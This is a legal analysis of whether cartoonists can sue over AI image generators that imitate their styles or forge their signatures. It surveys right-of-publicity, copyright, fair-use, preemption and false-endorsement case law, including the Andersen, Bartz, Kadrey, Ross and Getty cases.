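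The maker of the face-swapping app Reface failed for a similar reason. *Reface/Off?* (2023), the law firm Perkins Coie's account of the trial judge's ruling, explains that the company passed the first step because Kyland Young was a celebrity and the technology was a matter of public interest. But the app changed little except his face, and the judge thought Hallmark's card had arguably transformed Hilton more.

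In Sarah Andersen's case, DeviantArt filed an anti-SLAPP motion against the publicity claims. It argued that its generator drew on billions of images and the user's directions to make a new work with a different purpose. The artists replied that the parties disputed how much of an artist's style appeared in the pictures, and whether users wanted a copy of the artist's work or something new. Judge Orrick postponed ruling on the motion and on transformative use. He thought the artists' concession that outputs rarely matched their works might point to transformation, but the artists still had to clarify their claims, and he wanted evidence about pictures made from prompts that named particular artists. The artists later dropped the publicity claims, so he never had to decide either question.

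His caution does not necessarily conflict with *Winter*, where the California Supreme Court encouraged judges to settle such cases early by looking at the work. The judges in *Winter* had the comics in front of them, while Andersen was challenging what a generator could produce, with no particular picture for the judge to compare. Loper has a picture, so he might get a quicker ruling, though it might not be in his favor.

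### A tribute, a parody and an advertisement

The Parton cartoon adds something to Dolly Parton and Tim Curry by sending them to heaven together and giving her a joke, so her heirs would have to overcome a serious free-speech defence. But it uses Loper's identity only by attaching his name to a picture, and it gives viewers no information about him apart from the false claim that he drew it.

OpenAI's best argument would come from the fourth factor. People shared the cartoon because of Parton and Curry, and most had probably never heard of Loper. The court in Saderup's case said a publicity claim generally fails when a work's value doesn't come mainly from the fame of the celebrity depicted. A judge who applied that sentence mechanically would rule for OpenAI.

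Applying the court's reasoning to the Parton cartoon would be a mistake. The court was thinking of pictures whose value comes from "the creativity, skill, and reputation of the artist". The cartoon carries a false Loper signature, so OpenAI would be defending itself with a reputation it had taken from him.

OpenAI would also have to explain whose speech the cartoon is. The fan had the idea, and ChatGPT produced the drawing, including a name that neither she nor anyone at OpenAI seems to have chosen. In 2025, at an early stage of a suit against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Other judges may disagree, and OpenAI could rely on its users' right to make and receive pictures. The fan's defence is stronger, because she was paying tribute to a dead singer and sold nothing.

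Suppose another cartoonist draws a man labelled "Brendan Loper" trying to have his own fountain pen arrested for forgery, signs the drawing with her own name and sells prints. The joke needs Loper's name, and readers know she drew it. California would probably treat him as raw material for her own work, and New York would probably protect the drawing as it protected the devil painting. Missouri's judges refused Twist an injunction partly because it could have stopped a parody of him. Her defence would not depend on whether the joke was kind or well drawn.

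It would be harder if she signed the drawing BLOPER as part of the joke. Some readers would recognise the mock signature as a comment on Loper, but others would think he drew the cartoon. A court would have to decide how her audience understood it, and a caption or her own name nearby would help her a great deal.

An advertisement signed BLOPER would have the weakest defence. Even if a café's poster had an original and very funny cartoon, the drawing would be there to sell coffee, and Loper's signature would suggest that he had worked for the café. Samsung called its robot a parody of Vanna White, but the Ninth Circuit rejected that defence because the advertisement's main message was to buy Samsung's video recorders.

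Sellers can advertise protected art by showing it, as Svenson did. OpenAI might claim the same freedom if it put the Parton cartoon in a launch video, but Svenson was promoting the photographs themselves, while OpenAI would be promoting an image generator. A court could let the fan keep her cartoon online and still hold OpenAI liable for the video.

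## Copyright claims over style and training, and when they displace publicity claims

Copyright, like free speech, is a federal limit on state publicity claims. The Copyright Act displaces, or preempts, a state claim that protects the same thing as copyright in the same way. An artist who sues over an imitation therefore has to show that her claim is about the use of her identity, because the defendant will argue that it is about the copying of her drawings.

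### What each claim protects

Copyright protects particular works. Brendan Loper gets a separate copyright in each cartoon when he draws it, and it lasts until 70 years after his death. If he sells that copyright, only the buyer can sue over copies. Dr. Seuss could sue only over the use of his name after Judge Herlands held that Liberty had acquired every right in his magazine cartoons. Many singers can't sue over copies of their recordings either, because record companies own them. Loper is better placed because New Yorker artists keep ownership of their drawings.

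A publicity claim belongs to the person whose identity someone used, and Loper can bring one without registering anything. But the owner of an American work must register it before suing for copyright infringement. In his 2023 ruling in Sarah Andersen's lawsuit, Judge Orrick dismissed Kelly McKernan's and Karla Ortiz's copyright claims because neither had registered any pictures, and he limited Andersen's to the 16 collections she had registered.

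Late registration also limits what an artist can recover. An artist who registers in time can choose a fixed award of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful, and can ask for legal fees. An artist who registers only after the copying has begun usually has to prove losses or the copier's profits.

A magazine's copyright registration may not cover its contributors' work. In *Morris v. Business Concepts* (2001), the Second Circuit held that Condé Nast's registration of issues of *Allure* did not cover columns whose writer had kept her copyright. Condé Nast also publishes *The New Yorker*, so cartoonists there would be unwise to rely on the magazine's registration.

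### Why copyright leaves style free

Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes ideas, methods and concepts from protection. It doesn't mention style, but courts treat a general manner of drawing as closer to an idea than to a finished picture. Otherwise the first person to draw in a certain way could stop others from making pictures that don't resemble any particular drawing of hers.

Saul Steinberg, one of the artists whose signature ChatGPT has forged, won the best-known case on the boundary between style and protected expression. His 1976 New Yorker cover showed the world as a Manhattan resident might see it, with a few detailed city blocks in front and the rest of the planet shrinking behind them. In 1984 Columbia Pictures advertised the film *Moscow on the Hudson* with a poster that showed the view in the other direction, across the Atlantic to a tiny Moscow. The studio's art director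 admitted buying a copy of Steinberg's picture and referring to it.

In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), Judge Louis Stanton ruled for Steinberg without a trial. He said anyone could use the idea of a self-centred map of the world, but Columbia's poster also repeated the ornaments, windows and water towers of Steinberg's buildings, the arrangement of the blocks and the spiky lettering. Stanton called style "one ingredient" of an artist's expression and counted the similar style in Steinberg's favour.

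That sentence doesn't protect style alone, though an artist could read it that way. Steinberg could compare the poster with one of his own pictures, and style was one of many things the two had in common. If Columbia had commissioned a drawing of a Chicago bus queue in his style, he would have had no such picture to compare it with.

Recurring characters are a partial exception. Copyright can protect a character that looks and behaves consistently and is distinctive enough, a rule the Ninth Circuit applied to the Batmobile in 2015. George Booth repeatedly drew a scruffy bull terrier, so his heirs might have a claim over a new picture of that dog even if it copied no particular cartoon. Most New Yorker cartoonists draw new people for each joke and have no comparable character.

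### Proving that a generated picture copies

To win a copyright claim over a particular output, an artist has to prove that the defendant copied from the artist's work and that the output is substantially similar to it, meaning that it took enough of the work's protected expression. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so plaintiffs usually show that the defendant had access to the work, meaning a reasonable chance to see it, and that the two pictures share features that are unlikely to be a coincidence.

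The Ninth Circuit uses two tests to answer the second question. Under the extrinsic test, a court compares specific expressive elements and disregards whatever copyright doesn't protect. Under the intrinsic test, a jury decides whether an ordinary reasonable viewer would find the expression similar.

With an image generator, access means that the work was in the training data. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it trained on Loper's cartoons, but the signature is good evidence that it trained on some of them. The full stop after Pat Byrnes's name is even better evidence that it trained on some of his.

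The copyright claim over the Parton cartoon fails on substantial similarity. No press report identifies a Loper drawing that the cartoon copies. Heaven is a standard setting for cartoons, and anyone can use a single panel with a line of dialogue. The rest is mostly the picture of Parton and Curry, and Loper is not known to have drawn them together. The owners of *The Rocky Horror Picture Show* might have a better copyright claim than Loper, since Curry is in his costume from the film.

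The BLOPER signature doesn't save the claim, because the Copyright Office won't register names, short phrases or simple variations in lettering. Copying it is therefore not in itself copyright infringement, even though it is the only part of the picture that points to Loper.

Andersen and her fellow artists first tried to avoid this problem by arguing that every picture from Stable Diffusion was a derivative work, or adaptation, of the pictures in its training data. Their theory would have made any cartoon from an image generator unlawful, even one that resembled no existing picture. Judge Orrick doubted that the claim could succeed without some showing of similarity, and he found it implausible that all of the billions of training images were copyrighted.

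### Copying drawings to build a model

A training claim doesn't need an infringing output, because the artist is objecting to the copies developers make when they collect pictures and again when they feed them to a model. Andersen's training claim against Stability AI survived in 2023. To show that her work was in the collection, she relied on a search for her name on haveibeentrained.com, which lets people search the LAION datasets behind Stable Diffusion. The judge accepted this for the time being, given that LAION had gathered five billion images. Loper has no comparable way to search OpenAI's data.

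The artists also argue that the trained model is itself an illegal copy because it holds their pictures in compressed form. Stability's chief executive had supported this argument by saying that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. The companies replied that a program could not possibly contain five billion pictures. The arithmetic supports them for the collection as a whole, because two gigabytes spread evenly over five billion pictures leaves less than half a byte for each, and storing one typed letter takes a full byte.

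But a model retains some of its training material better than the rest. The artists cited academic research showing that such models can sometimes reproduce training images closely. A recurring signature is more likely to be retained than any single joke, so a model could hold a nearly perfect BLOPER, which copyright doesn't protect, and only traces of the protected cartoons.

In August 2024 Judge Orrick let the copyright claims go forward against all four defendants, who by then included the video and image company Runway. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Orrick denies in part motion to dismiss* reproduces long passages of the order. He accepted that the artists had plausibly alleged that protected parts of their works remained in the models. He also accepted the theory that Stability had induced its users to infringe. The Supreme Court had refused in 1984 to hold Sony liable merely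 for selling video recorders, which people could use lawfully, but Orrick thought this case was different because the artists claimed that Stable Diffusion was built from copyrighted works and drew on them whenever it ran. He left for later the question of whether close copies were a glitch or a design choice.

The artists had told the judge that they were not basing a publicity claim on prompts containing their names. In the new complaint, they used pictures made from such prompts to show that the generators had learned from their work, and the judge thought the pictures helped make the copyright claims plausible. Pictures made by prompting with an artist's name can therefore be useful evidence in a copyright case, even though copyright doesn't protect the name.

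### Fair use and the rulings on training

The main defence to a training claim is fair use. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. The first factor includes whether the use is transformative, which in copyright mostly means that it serves a new purpose. The transformative use test in publicity law asks whether a work adds enough to a person's likeness.

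Three American rulings from 2025 have shaped the argument over AI. None of them concerned pictures.

| Case | What the company copied | Ruling in 2025 | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Short summaries of court decisions | Not fair use | Upheld on appeal in September 2026 |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Books, some bought and some pirated | Training was fair use, but keeping a pirated library was not | Settled for $1.5 billion |
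| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Books by thirteen authors | Fair use, for lack of evidence of market harm | Claims over file-sharing continue |

In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup of the federal trial court in San Francisco held in June 2025 that Anthropic could train its Claude models on books. He called the use "exceedingly transformative". He compared the authors' concern that the models would produce competing books to a complaint that schools teach children to write. But he held that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download more than seven million pirated books to keep in a permanent library.

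That left the company facing a trial over the pirated copies, and it settled. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that the court gave the deal final approval in July 2026. The deal pays roughly $3,000 a book, and only for books whose owners or publishers had registered them in time. A cartoonist who had never registered a drawing would get nothing from a settlement on those terms.

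Two days after Alsup's ruling, his colleague Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey*. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found Meta's use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence of it. He said other authors might succeed. A model can flood the market with competing works faster than any schoolchild could write them, and he thought this "market dilution" could count against a company even if none of the new works infringed. He expected the harm to vary. Robert Caro's famous biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably keep selling, but lesser-known Johnson biographies might not.

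Dilution gives style some weight in a copyright case. An unsigned imitation of a Loper cartoon infringes nothing by itself, but thousands of them could help show that training on his work hurt his market. The Copyright Office took a similar view in a draft report released in May 2025. Loper would need evidence of lost income, for example that companies that used to license New Yorker cartoons for presentations now generate them with ChatGPT. Chhabria's example also suggests that the most famous cartoonists would have the hardest time proving this harm.

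The thirteen authors asked for permission to appeal in June 2026, telling the judge that courts had already reached different answers, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. The remaining dispute concerns Meta's use of BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that uploads pieces of a file to other people while downloading it. Meta argues that any such uploading was part of a fair use, as Van der Sar explains in *Rightsholders Can’t Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta’s Seeding Defense*.

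In *Ross*, however, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled in February 2025 that the use of 2,243 headnotes to train an AI system infringed copyright and was not fair use. Headnotes are short summaries of the points a court decided, written by editors at Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a rival search engine and hired a contractor to write about 25,000 practice memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court decisions. The contractor's writers based many of the questions on headnotes, and Ross trained its system on the memos. According to the law firm FKKS, Bibas felt able to judge the similarity between the questions and the headnotes without an expert because he was an ordinary user of headnotes himself.

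On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the ruling against Ross in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Writing for the court, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had copied Westlaw's headnotes for a purpose highly similar to Westlaw's own and hoped to replace it, and some law firms did switch. Ross's customers never saw the headnotes, because its search engine returned only passages from court decisions. The ruling helps artists because it means that copying during training can infringe even when the output contains nothing protected.

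Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express the idea. That objection has some force for a one-sentence summary of a legal rule but almost none for a cartoon, since a joke about heaven can be drawn in many ways.

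Before the ruling, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's system was not generative, that headnotes are not very creative, and that the two companies competed directly. The first difference helps OpenAI, because judges in California have found generative training highly transformative. The second helps cartoonists, whose drawings are highly creative. The third could help either side. OpenAI would call ChatGPT a general tool, but people who want a funny drawing can now get one from it, sometimes with a cartoonist's signature.

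Judges also disagree about whether to count lost licence fees as harm. Bibas counted the harm to a potential market for AI training data, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) expected this part of his ruling to influence later courts. Alsup and Chhabria did not count it, and Chhabria thought the argument circular, because a company owes a fee for training only if training without permission is unlawful. Condé Nast's deal with OpenAI is some evidence that a licensing market exists for magazine publishers, although the magazine says it has never allowed anyone to train on its cartoons.

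The Third Circuit's decision doesn't bind courts in California or New York. Ross told the full court that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* that the court refused on 2 December to rehear the case and that Ross plans to take it to the Supreme Court. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that the judge in a California suit by music publishers over song lyrics called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" at an autumn hearing and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the outputs in dispute.

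Andersen's case is the main one for artists to follow, but it is slow. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the judge will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether the artists can represent a larger class and whether either side should win without a trial. The opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026. He has not set a trial date, though he wrote that he doesn't expect to grant more delays. The copyright claims against all four companies are continuing, and so are federal claims against Midjourney for misleading consumers. Nearly four years after Andersen sued, no judge has decided whether training an image generator on her comics was fair use.

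### The two-step test for preemption

A cartoonist who can't win on copyright may turn back to the right of publicity, and at that point the defendant will raise section 301 of the Copyright Act. It displaces a state claim when two things are true:

1. The claim concerns material within the subject matter of copyright, such as drawings, writings, photographs or sound recordings.
2. The state right is equivalent to one of the rights that copyright gives, which are mainly the rights to copy, adapt, distribute, perform and display a work.

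The claim survives if either answer is no. At the second step, judges look for an extra element, such as a broken promise of confidentiality, that makes the claim different in kind from a copyright claim.

At the first step, many courts, including the Ninth Circuit, hold that material can fall within copyright's subject matter even if copyright doesn't protect it. Otherwise, a state could give someone exclusive control of an idea that Congress deliberately left free for everyone. So although copyright doesn't protect style, section 301 can still preempt a state claim over it.

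### Two singers and a basketball team

In *Laws v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2006), the singer Debra Laws sued in California over the use of her voice and name after "All I Have", a hit by Jennifer Lopez and LL Cool J, sampled her 1981 recording "Very Special". Sony had a licence from the company that controlled the recording, but nobody had asked Laws. The Ninth Circuit held that copyright law preempted her claims. The first step of the preemption test was met because her voice was part of a sound recording. The second was met because she was objecting to the copying of that recording, and the commercial purpose that section 3344 requires was not enough to make her claim different from a copyright claim.

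Commercial use is the hardest part of an artist's publicity claim to prove, and proving it doesn't by itself save the claim from preemption.

The court distinguished Bette Midler's successful claim, in which Ford's agency had used an imitator instead of a recording of her. The Ninth Circuit had reasoned in that 1988 case that copyright cannot protect a voice, because its sounds are not fixed in a recording or on paper. Laws lost because her claim was over a recording of her real voice.

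In *Maloney v. T3Media* (2017), Patrick Maloney and Tim Judge, former basketball players for the Catholic University of America, sued over a website that sold downloads of photographs of college games, including theirs, for $20 to $30 each. The Ninth Circuit held that copyright law displaced their publicity claims because the photographs were artistic works distributed for personal use. The court said that players could still bring publicity claims over the use of their likenesses on merchandise or in advertising.

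The court had to explain how the case differed from *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), which allowed surfers to sue over an old competition photograph. Abercrombie had printed the photograph in a clothing catalogue with their names and sold shirts like those they wore in it. That photograph was also under copyright, but Abercrombie was using the surfers to sell clothes, while the customers in *Maloney* were buying only the photographs.

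The Second Circuit, which covers New York, addressed preemption in *In re Jackson* (2020), a case that arose in the bankruptcy of Curtis Jackson, the rapper 50 Cent. The rapper Rick Ross had released a free mixtape on which he performed over the music of Jackson's "In Da Club" and sampled Jackson singing the chorus. The track listing credited 50 Cent. Jackson didn't own the copyright in the recording, so he sued under Connecticut's right of publicity.

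Judge Pierre Leval ruled against Jackson on two grounds. The first was section 301, because the claim was mainly about the sample, a copyrighted recording, and the use of Jackson's name only identified the singer. The second was implied preemption, which applies when a state claim would interfere with the federal copyright system, even if section 301 doesn't settle the matter. Leval found that Jackson was not defending a state interest outside copyright, such as preventing a false endorsement or an invasion of privacy. Ross had not suggested that Jackson approved of the mixtape.

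The plaintiffs in all three cases complained about genuine recordings or photographs of themselves. None of them owned the copyright, and a successful publicity claim would have let them veto the copyright owner's licenses. Nobody had told the public anything false about who was singing or playing.

### Styles, names and the BLOPER signature

The same distinction appears in a footnote to Judge Orrick's 2023 ruling in Andersen's case. He wrote that the companies had made "a strong showing of preemption" to the extent that the artists based their publicity claims on their styles. He left the question open for names. Once the artists had limited their claims, he could decide whether they were trying to protect their pictures under another label or to protect "their names and goodwill". The artists dropped the publicity claims, so he never decided the question. In 2024 he dismissed their unjust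 enrichment claims as preempted because they had not identified an extra element that distinguished those claims from copyright claims, but he allowed them to try again, according to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case*.

He was right about style. A drawing is plainly within copyright's subject matter, and an artist's right to stop others from making drawings that look like hers would work much like the right to stop copies and adaptations. Any comparison to Midler's voice is weak because a style, unlike a voice, exists only in the drawings. A state that banned imitations of a style would also be protecting something that copyright deliberately leaves free.

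Loper's claim over the Parton cartoon should survive at step one, because a name is not a work of authorship. OpenAI would argue that BLOPER is part of a picture, as Debra Laws's voice was part of a recording. The comparison fails because Loper could make the same complaint if the letters appeared under a drawing in nobody's style. In New York, he would also have an answer to Leval's question, because a claim for copying doesn't serve the interest in preventing false statements about who drew something.

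OpenAI's better argument comes from *Maloney*. OpenAI gave the fan a picture for her own use and didn't put it on merchandise or in an advertisement, and the Ninth Circuit held that claims over that kind of distribution fall under copyright law. If a court applied this rule to signatures, the commercial-use requirement would return in a stricter form. Loper could rely on the words "commercially or otherwise" in California's common law and still lose because nobody had used his name to sell anything. But *Maloney* concerned likenesses in a photograph whose copyright someone else could license. The Parton cartoon is a false attribution, and it is doubtful that anyone owns a copyright in it, because the Copyright Office doesn't register pictures that a machine produces from a simple prompt.

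Small changes to the facts would change the answer. If ChatGPT returned an unsigned cartoon in Loper's manner, a publicity claim over it would probably be preempted, and he would have no copyright claim unless it resembled a particular drawing of his. If it returned a close copy of a real Loper cartoon with his signature on it, the signature would be accurate, and a court would probably treat his complaint as one about copying, as the Second Circuit treated Jackson's. He would have a good copyright claim, provided he had registered the drawing. If a café put either picture on a poster with the words "Brendan Loper drinks here", the claim over his name would survive preemption under both *Maloney* and *Downing*, and he could bring it alongside any copyright claim.

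An artist can plead both copyright and publicity claims, and a careful lawyer would keep them separate, basing the copyright claim on the drawings and the publicity claim on the artist's name. Andersen's first complaint mixed the two, which made it easy to argue that copyright law preempted the publicity claim.

| | Copyright | Right of publicity |
|---|---|---|
| What is protected | Particular drawings and, sometimes, distinctive characters. Not style, names or signatures | A person's name, likeness and other marks of identity, which differ by state. Probably not style |
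| Who can sue | Whoever owns the copyright or holds an exclusive licence, after registering an American work | The person identified, or heirs in some states, with no registration |
| What use must be proved | Copying of protected expression, in training or in an output. No commercial purpose needed | Use of the person's identity for advertising, trade or another advantage, depending on the state |
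| Main defences | Fair use, independent creation, a licence, lack of substantial similarity | Free speech, consent, incidental use, preemption and, in some courts, Section 230 |
| Remedies | Losses and profits, or $750 to $30,000 a work (up to $150,000 if wilful) with timely registration; injunctions; sometimes legal fees | Damages and injunctions, with minimum awards, profits and legal fees in some states |

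## Other laws against false attribution

The forged signature credits Brendan Loper with a drawing he didn't make, whether or not anyone made money from it. His most basic complaint, quoted by Landymore, was "My name is my name." Several laws deal with false credit, and most don't require a commercial purpose.

| Law | What it forbids | Must the artist prove a commercial purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Lanham Act, section 43(a) | Using a name in a way likely to mislead people about who made or approved something | Not a profit motive, but the name must be connected with goods or services |
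| Lanham Act, registered trademarks | Using a registered mark in a way likely to confuse buyers | The same |
| Copyright Act, section 1202(a) | Knowingly giving false author information in order to help or hide infringement | No |
| Visual Artists Rights Act | Naming an artist as the author of a "work of visual art" that the artist didn't make | No |
| French law | Failing to respect an author's name | No |

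### False endorsement

Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, covers names and symbols that nobody has registered. When the name is a person's, lawyers usually call the claim false endorsement. The plaintiff has to show three things:

1. The plaintiff has a protectable interest in the name, which for an artist usually means that the public connects it with the artist's work.
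2. The defendant used it in commerce, in connection with goods or services.
3. The use is likely to confuse people about who made the goods or services, or whether the plaintiff is connected with them or approved them.

This law has helped authors before. Theodor Geisel won under section 43(a) over the first tag on the Dr. Seuss dolls, although he lost his publicity claim. In 1992 Stephen King objected to a film released as *Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man*, which had little in common with his short story. The Second Circuit upheld an order against that credit but let the film's makers say it was based on his story.

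A link to goods or services is easier to prove than the commercial use that publicity statutes require. The requirement still protects the Parton fan, who offered neither goods nor services when she posted a tribute. OpenAI provides a service, but it could argue that nobody buys ChatGPT for one particular picture.

The AI company Cohere tried that argument against fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast. The publishers alleged that when Cohere's chatbot, Command, wasn't searching the web, it invented articles that users had requested and put the publishers' names on them. Cohere said that its customers paid for access whatever the answer was, and that each answer went only to the person who had asked. In *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, McMahon (2025), a federal judge in Manhattan, let the claim go ahead. The names appeared in a free trial that Cohere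 offered to win paying customers, which was enough at that stage.

Cohere also argued that the names were mere attribution. The publishers replied that, by the same logic, any company could put Chanel's name on handbags Chanel hadn't made, and McMahon agreed. The reply works for BLOPER too. Loper would have a harder time with the first element, because the publishers' trademarks were registered and Cohere didn't dispute their validity.

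OpenAI would probably cite *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), in which a company copied an old television series about the Second World War and sold it as its own. The Supreme Court held that the "origin" of goods means the producer of the physical goods, not the author of the ideas in them, so section 43(a) rarely helps artists whose work appears without credit. Loper, by contrast, is being credited with work that isn't his. McMahon held that *Dastar* doesn't bar that kind of claim, which lawyers call passing off. A federal judge in California reached the same conclusion in 2026, in a case about false watermarks.

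### Whom the signature confuses

Confusion is harder to prove. The fan knew that ChatGPT had made her cartoon, so she can't have thought Loper drew it. The strangers who wrote to him didn't know, but they weren't customers choosing an OpenAI product. Some courts count the confusion of onlookers anyway. In 1955 Judge Jerome Frank, who had named the right of publicity two years earlier, held that a cheap copy of an expensive clock could cause unlawful confusion because a buyer's visitors might take it for the original.

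A viewer who was sure that Loper drew the cartoon might still have no view about whether he approved of ChatGPT. His lawyers would answer that the statute covers confusion about origin as well as approval. According to Actu Alt Plus, the cartoonist Jason Adam Katzenstein combined origin and approval when he complained that ChatGPT attaches his name to work he doesn't endorse.

Condé Nast's licensing deal with OpenAI makes confusion about approval more plausible. McMahon thought users were especially likely to trust Command's invented articles because the publishers had announced licences with other AI companies. Someone who has heard of Condé Nast's deal might well assume it covers the cartoonists, although the magazine says it doesn't.

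### Midjourney's list of 4,700 names

Sarah Andersen and her fellow artists turned to the Lanham Act after Judge Orrick dismissed their publicity claims. Five of them, including Andersen and the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, sued Midjourney for false endorsement. They relied mainly on a list of about 4,700 artists that Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, had posted on Discord, the chat service where people used the generator. Holz called it a "style list" and promoted it as a guide to what the generator could do. They also alleged that Midjourney's "showcase" page displayed users' pictures in connection with the artists' names.

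Midjourney replied that nothing about the list was false, because its generator did recognise the names and appearing on a list doesn't mean that an artist endorses the product. It also pointed to a message in which Holz said the names came from Wikipedia and the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Judge Orrick refused to consider the message at such an early stage because the two sides disagreed about its meaning.

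The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024) let the claim continue. Judge Orrick thought the list and the showcase together could plausibly mislead people, and he left for later whether a reasonably careful consumer would believe that the artists had endorsed Midjourney. He also postponed ruling on Midjourney's free-speech defence, which relied on *Rogers v. Grimaldi*, because it was unclear to him whether promoting an image generator is itself artistic expression.

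The showcase may be better evidence than the list. Press reports at the time said the list also included Picasso and Van Gogh, whom no reader would think had approved of Midjourney, so it could easily be read as a list of available styles. But Midjourney itself had published the list to promote its product, and the publicity claims in 2023 had lacked a promotional use of that kind.

Loper has no such list or showcase to point to, but the falsehood in his case is much clearer. OpenAI can't say that he really drew Parton in heaven, whereas Midjourney could say that its generator did imitate Andersen.

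Judge Orrick also allowed a claim over trade dress, meaning the distinctive look of a product or its packaging. Each artist claimed a recognisable combination of features, which for Andersen included simple black-and-white drawing and a young woman with dark hair, big eyes and a striped shirt. They argued that Midjourney's software worked like a database of such looks, which users could call up by typing an artist's name. The judge acknowledged a leading treatise's view that courts have "almost uniformly" refused trademark protection for an artist's style, but he wanted a fuller record before deciding whether that applied. Of the claims in Andersen's case that come close to one over style, this has got the furthest. It depended heavily on Midjourney's use of the artists' names, so it wouldn't do much for an artist whose only evidence is unsigned imitations.

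Both Lanham Act claims are pending as of early December 2026. Any pretrial ruling on them will probably come after the September 2027 hearing. The artists want to represent everyone on the list whose name users typed into a prompt, so a win could help many people who never sued.

In June 2025 the court in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (Midpage, 2025) refused to make Midjourney hand over all its training datasets, partly because their contents had no bearing on false endorsement. Loper could therefore bring a false endorsement claim without proving that OpenAI trained on his cartoons, but he probably couldn't use the claim to find out whether it had.

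Similar claims failed for the voice actors who sued Lovo. Judge Oetken held that their voices didn't work as trademarks, because the voices were what the actors sold and not a sign of who was selling. Lovo had also given the clones invented names, so a customer who chose "Kyle Snow" had little reason to think of Paul Lehrman. Unlike the voices, a signature is there to identify who made the drawing, and anyone who knows Loper's work would know that BLOPER refers to him.

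### Registering a signature as a trademark

American law lets artists register their signatures as trademarks. In 1983 the appeal board at the US Patent and Trademark Office held that an artist's pseudonym, Ysabella, could serve as a trademark on original works of art. The New York rule that hurt Geisel, that a pen name isn't a "name", doesn't apply to trademarks.

Registration would give Loper a legal presumption that the mark is valid and his, so he could skip most of the argument about the first element. It would also give him nationwide priority over anyone who later adopted a similar mark for similar goods. If someone put a counterfeit of the mark on the kind of goods it was registered for, he could ask for a fixed award of $1,000 to $200,000, or up to $2 million if the counterfeiting was wilful, which could matter a lot against a seller of signed prints. He would still have to prove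 the link to goods or services and the likelihood of confusion.

The closest test of such a claim against an AI company is Getty Images's suit against Stability AI, which concerned both copyright and the false watermarks on Stable Diffusion's pictures. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court in London ruled on the case in November 2025, and Getty lost most of it. Adde (2026) reports in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the judge rejected the remaining copyright claim, which concerned the distribution of the model in Britain. On trademarks, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, she found limited infringement and no dilution, meaning no harm to the distinctiveness or reputation of the marks.

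The judge found only limited infringement because Getty had shown watermarks on just a few pictures from early versions of the model and had no evidence that anyone in Britain had received a watermarked picture from the later versions. The judge also gave little weight to pictures Getty had obtained with contrived prompts, such as its own captions. Loper has stronger evidence on this point because a real user got the BLOPER cartoon from an ordinary request.

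Stability argued that its users were responsible for whatever their prompts produced. The judge disagreed because Stability controlled the training data and the users hadn't asked for watermarks. OpenAI would face the same reasoning in a British court. American courts don't have to follow British judgments, but they can cite them if they find them persuasive.

Getty's parallel case in California has gone better so far. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), Judge Trina Thompson of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed all of Getty's trademark claims to proceed. She thought people who saw a distorted Getty watermark on a generated picture might be confused "to some extent", which was enough at the complaint stage. Trial is set for January 2028.

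One of those claims is for dilution, which doesn't require confusion but protects only marks famous enough to be household names. As evidence of fame, Getty cited eight registered trademarks, more than 708,000 customers in a year and 2.8 billion searches a year on its website. No New Yorker cartoonist could match that, and most Americans would not recognise BLOPER.

OpenAI already faces a Lanham Act suit over false attribution. Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster say that ChatGPT displays errors beside their trademarks, according to *Citation frustration part II*, an article by the law firm Reed Smith. A ruling may take some time, since AI Law Wiki's *News April 26 2026* (2026) lists the case as stayed.

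### False information about a work's author

Section 1202 of the Copyright Act protects "copyright management information", which includes a work's title and the names of its author and copyright owner. Congress added the section in 1998 because it worried that people would remove or replace these details in digital files. Section 1202(a) prohibits providing false information of this kind, and a signature that names the wrong author fits that description well.

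The hard part for a plaintiff is proving the defendant's state of mind. Getty Images (2026) accepted in a court filing that the defendant must know that the information is false and must also intend to "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal infringement". Someone who prints pirated copies of a cartoon and puts his own name on them could easily meet both requirements.

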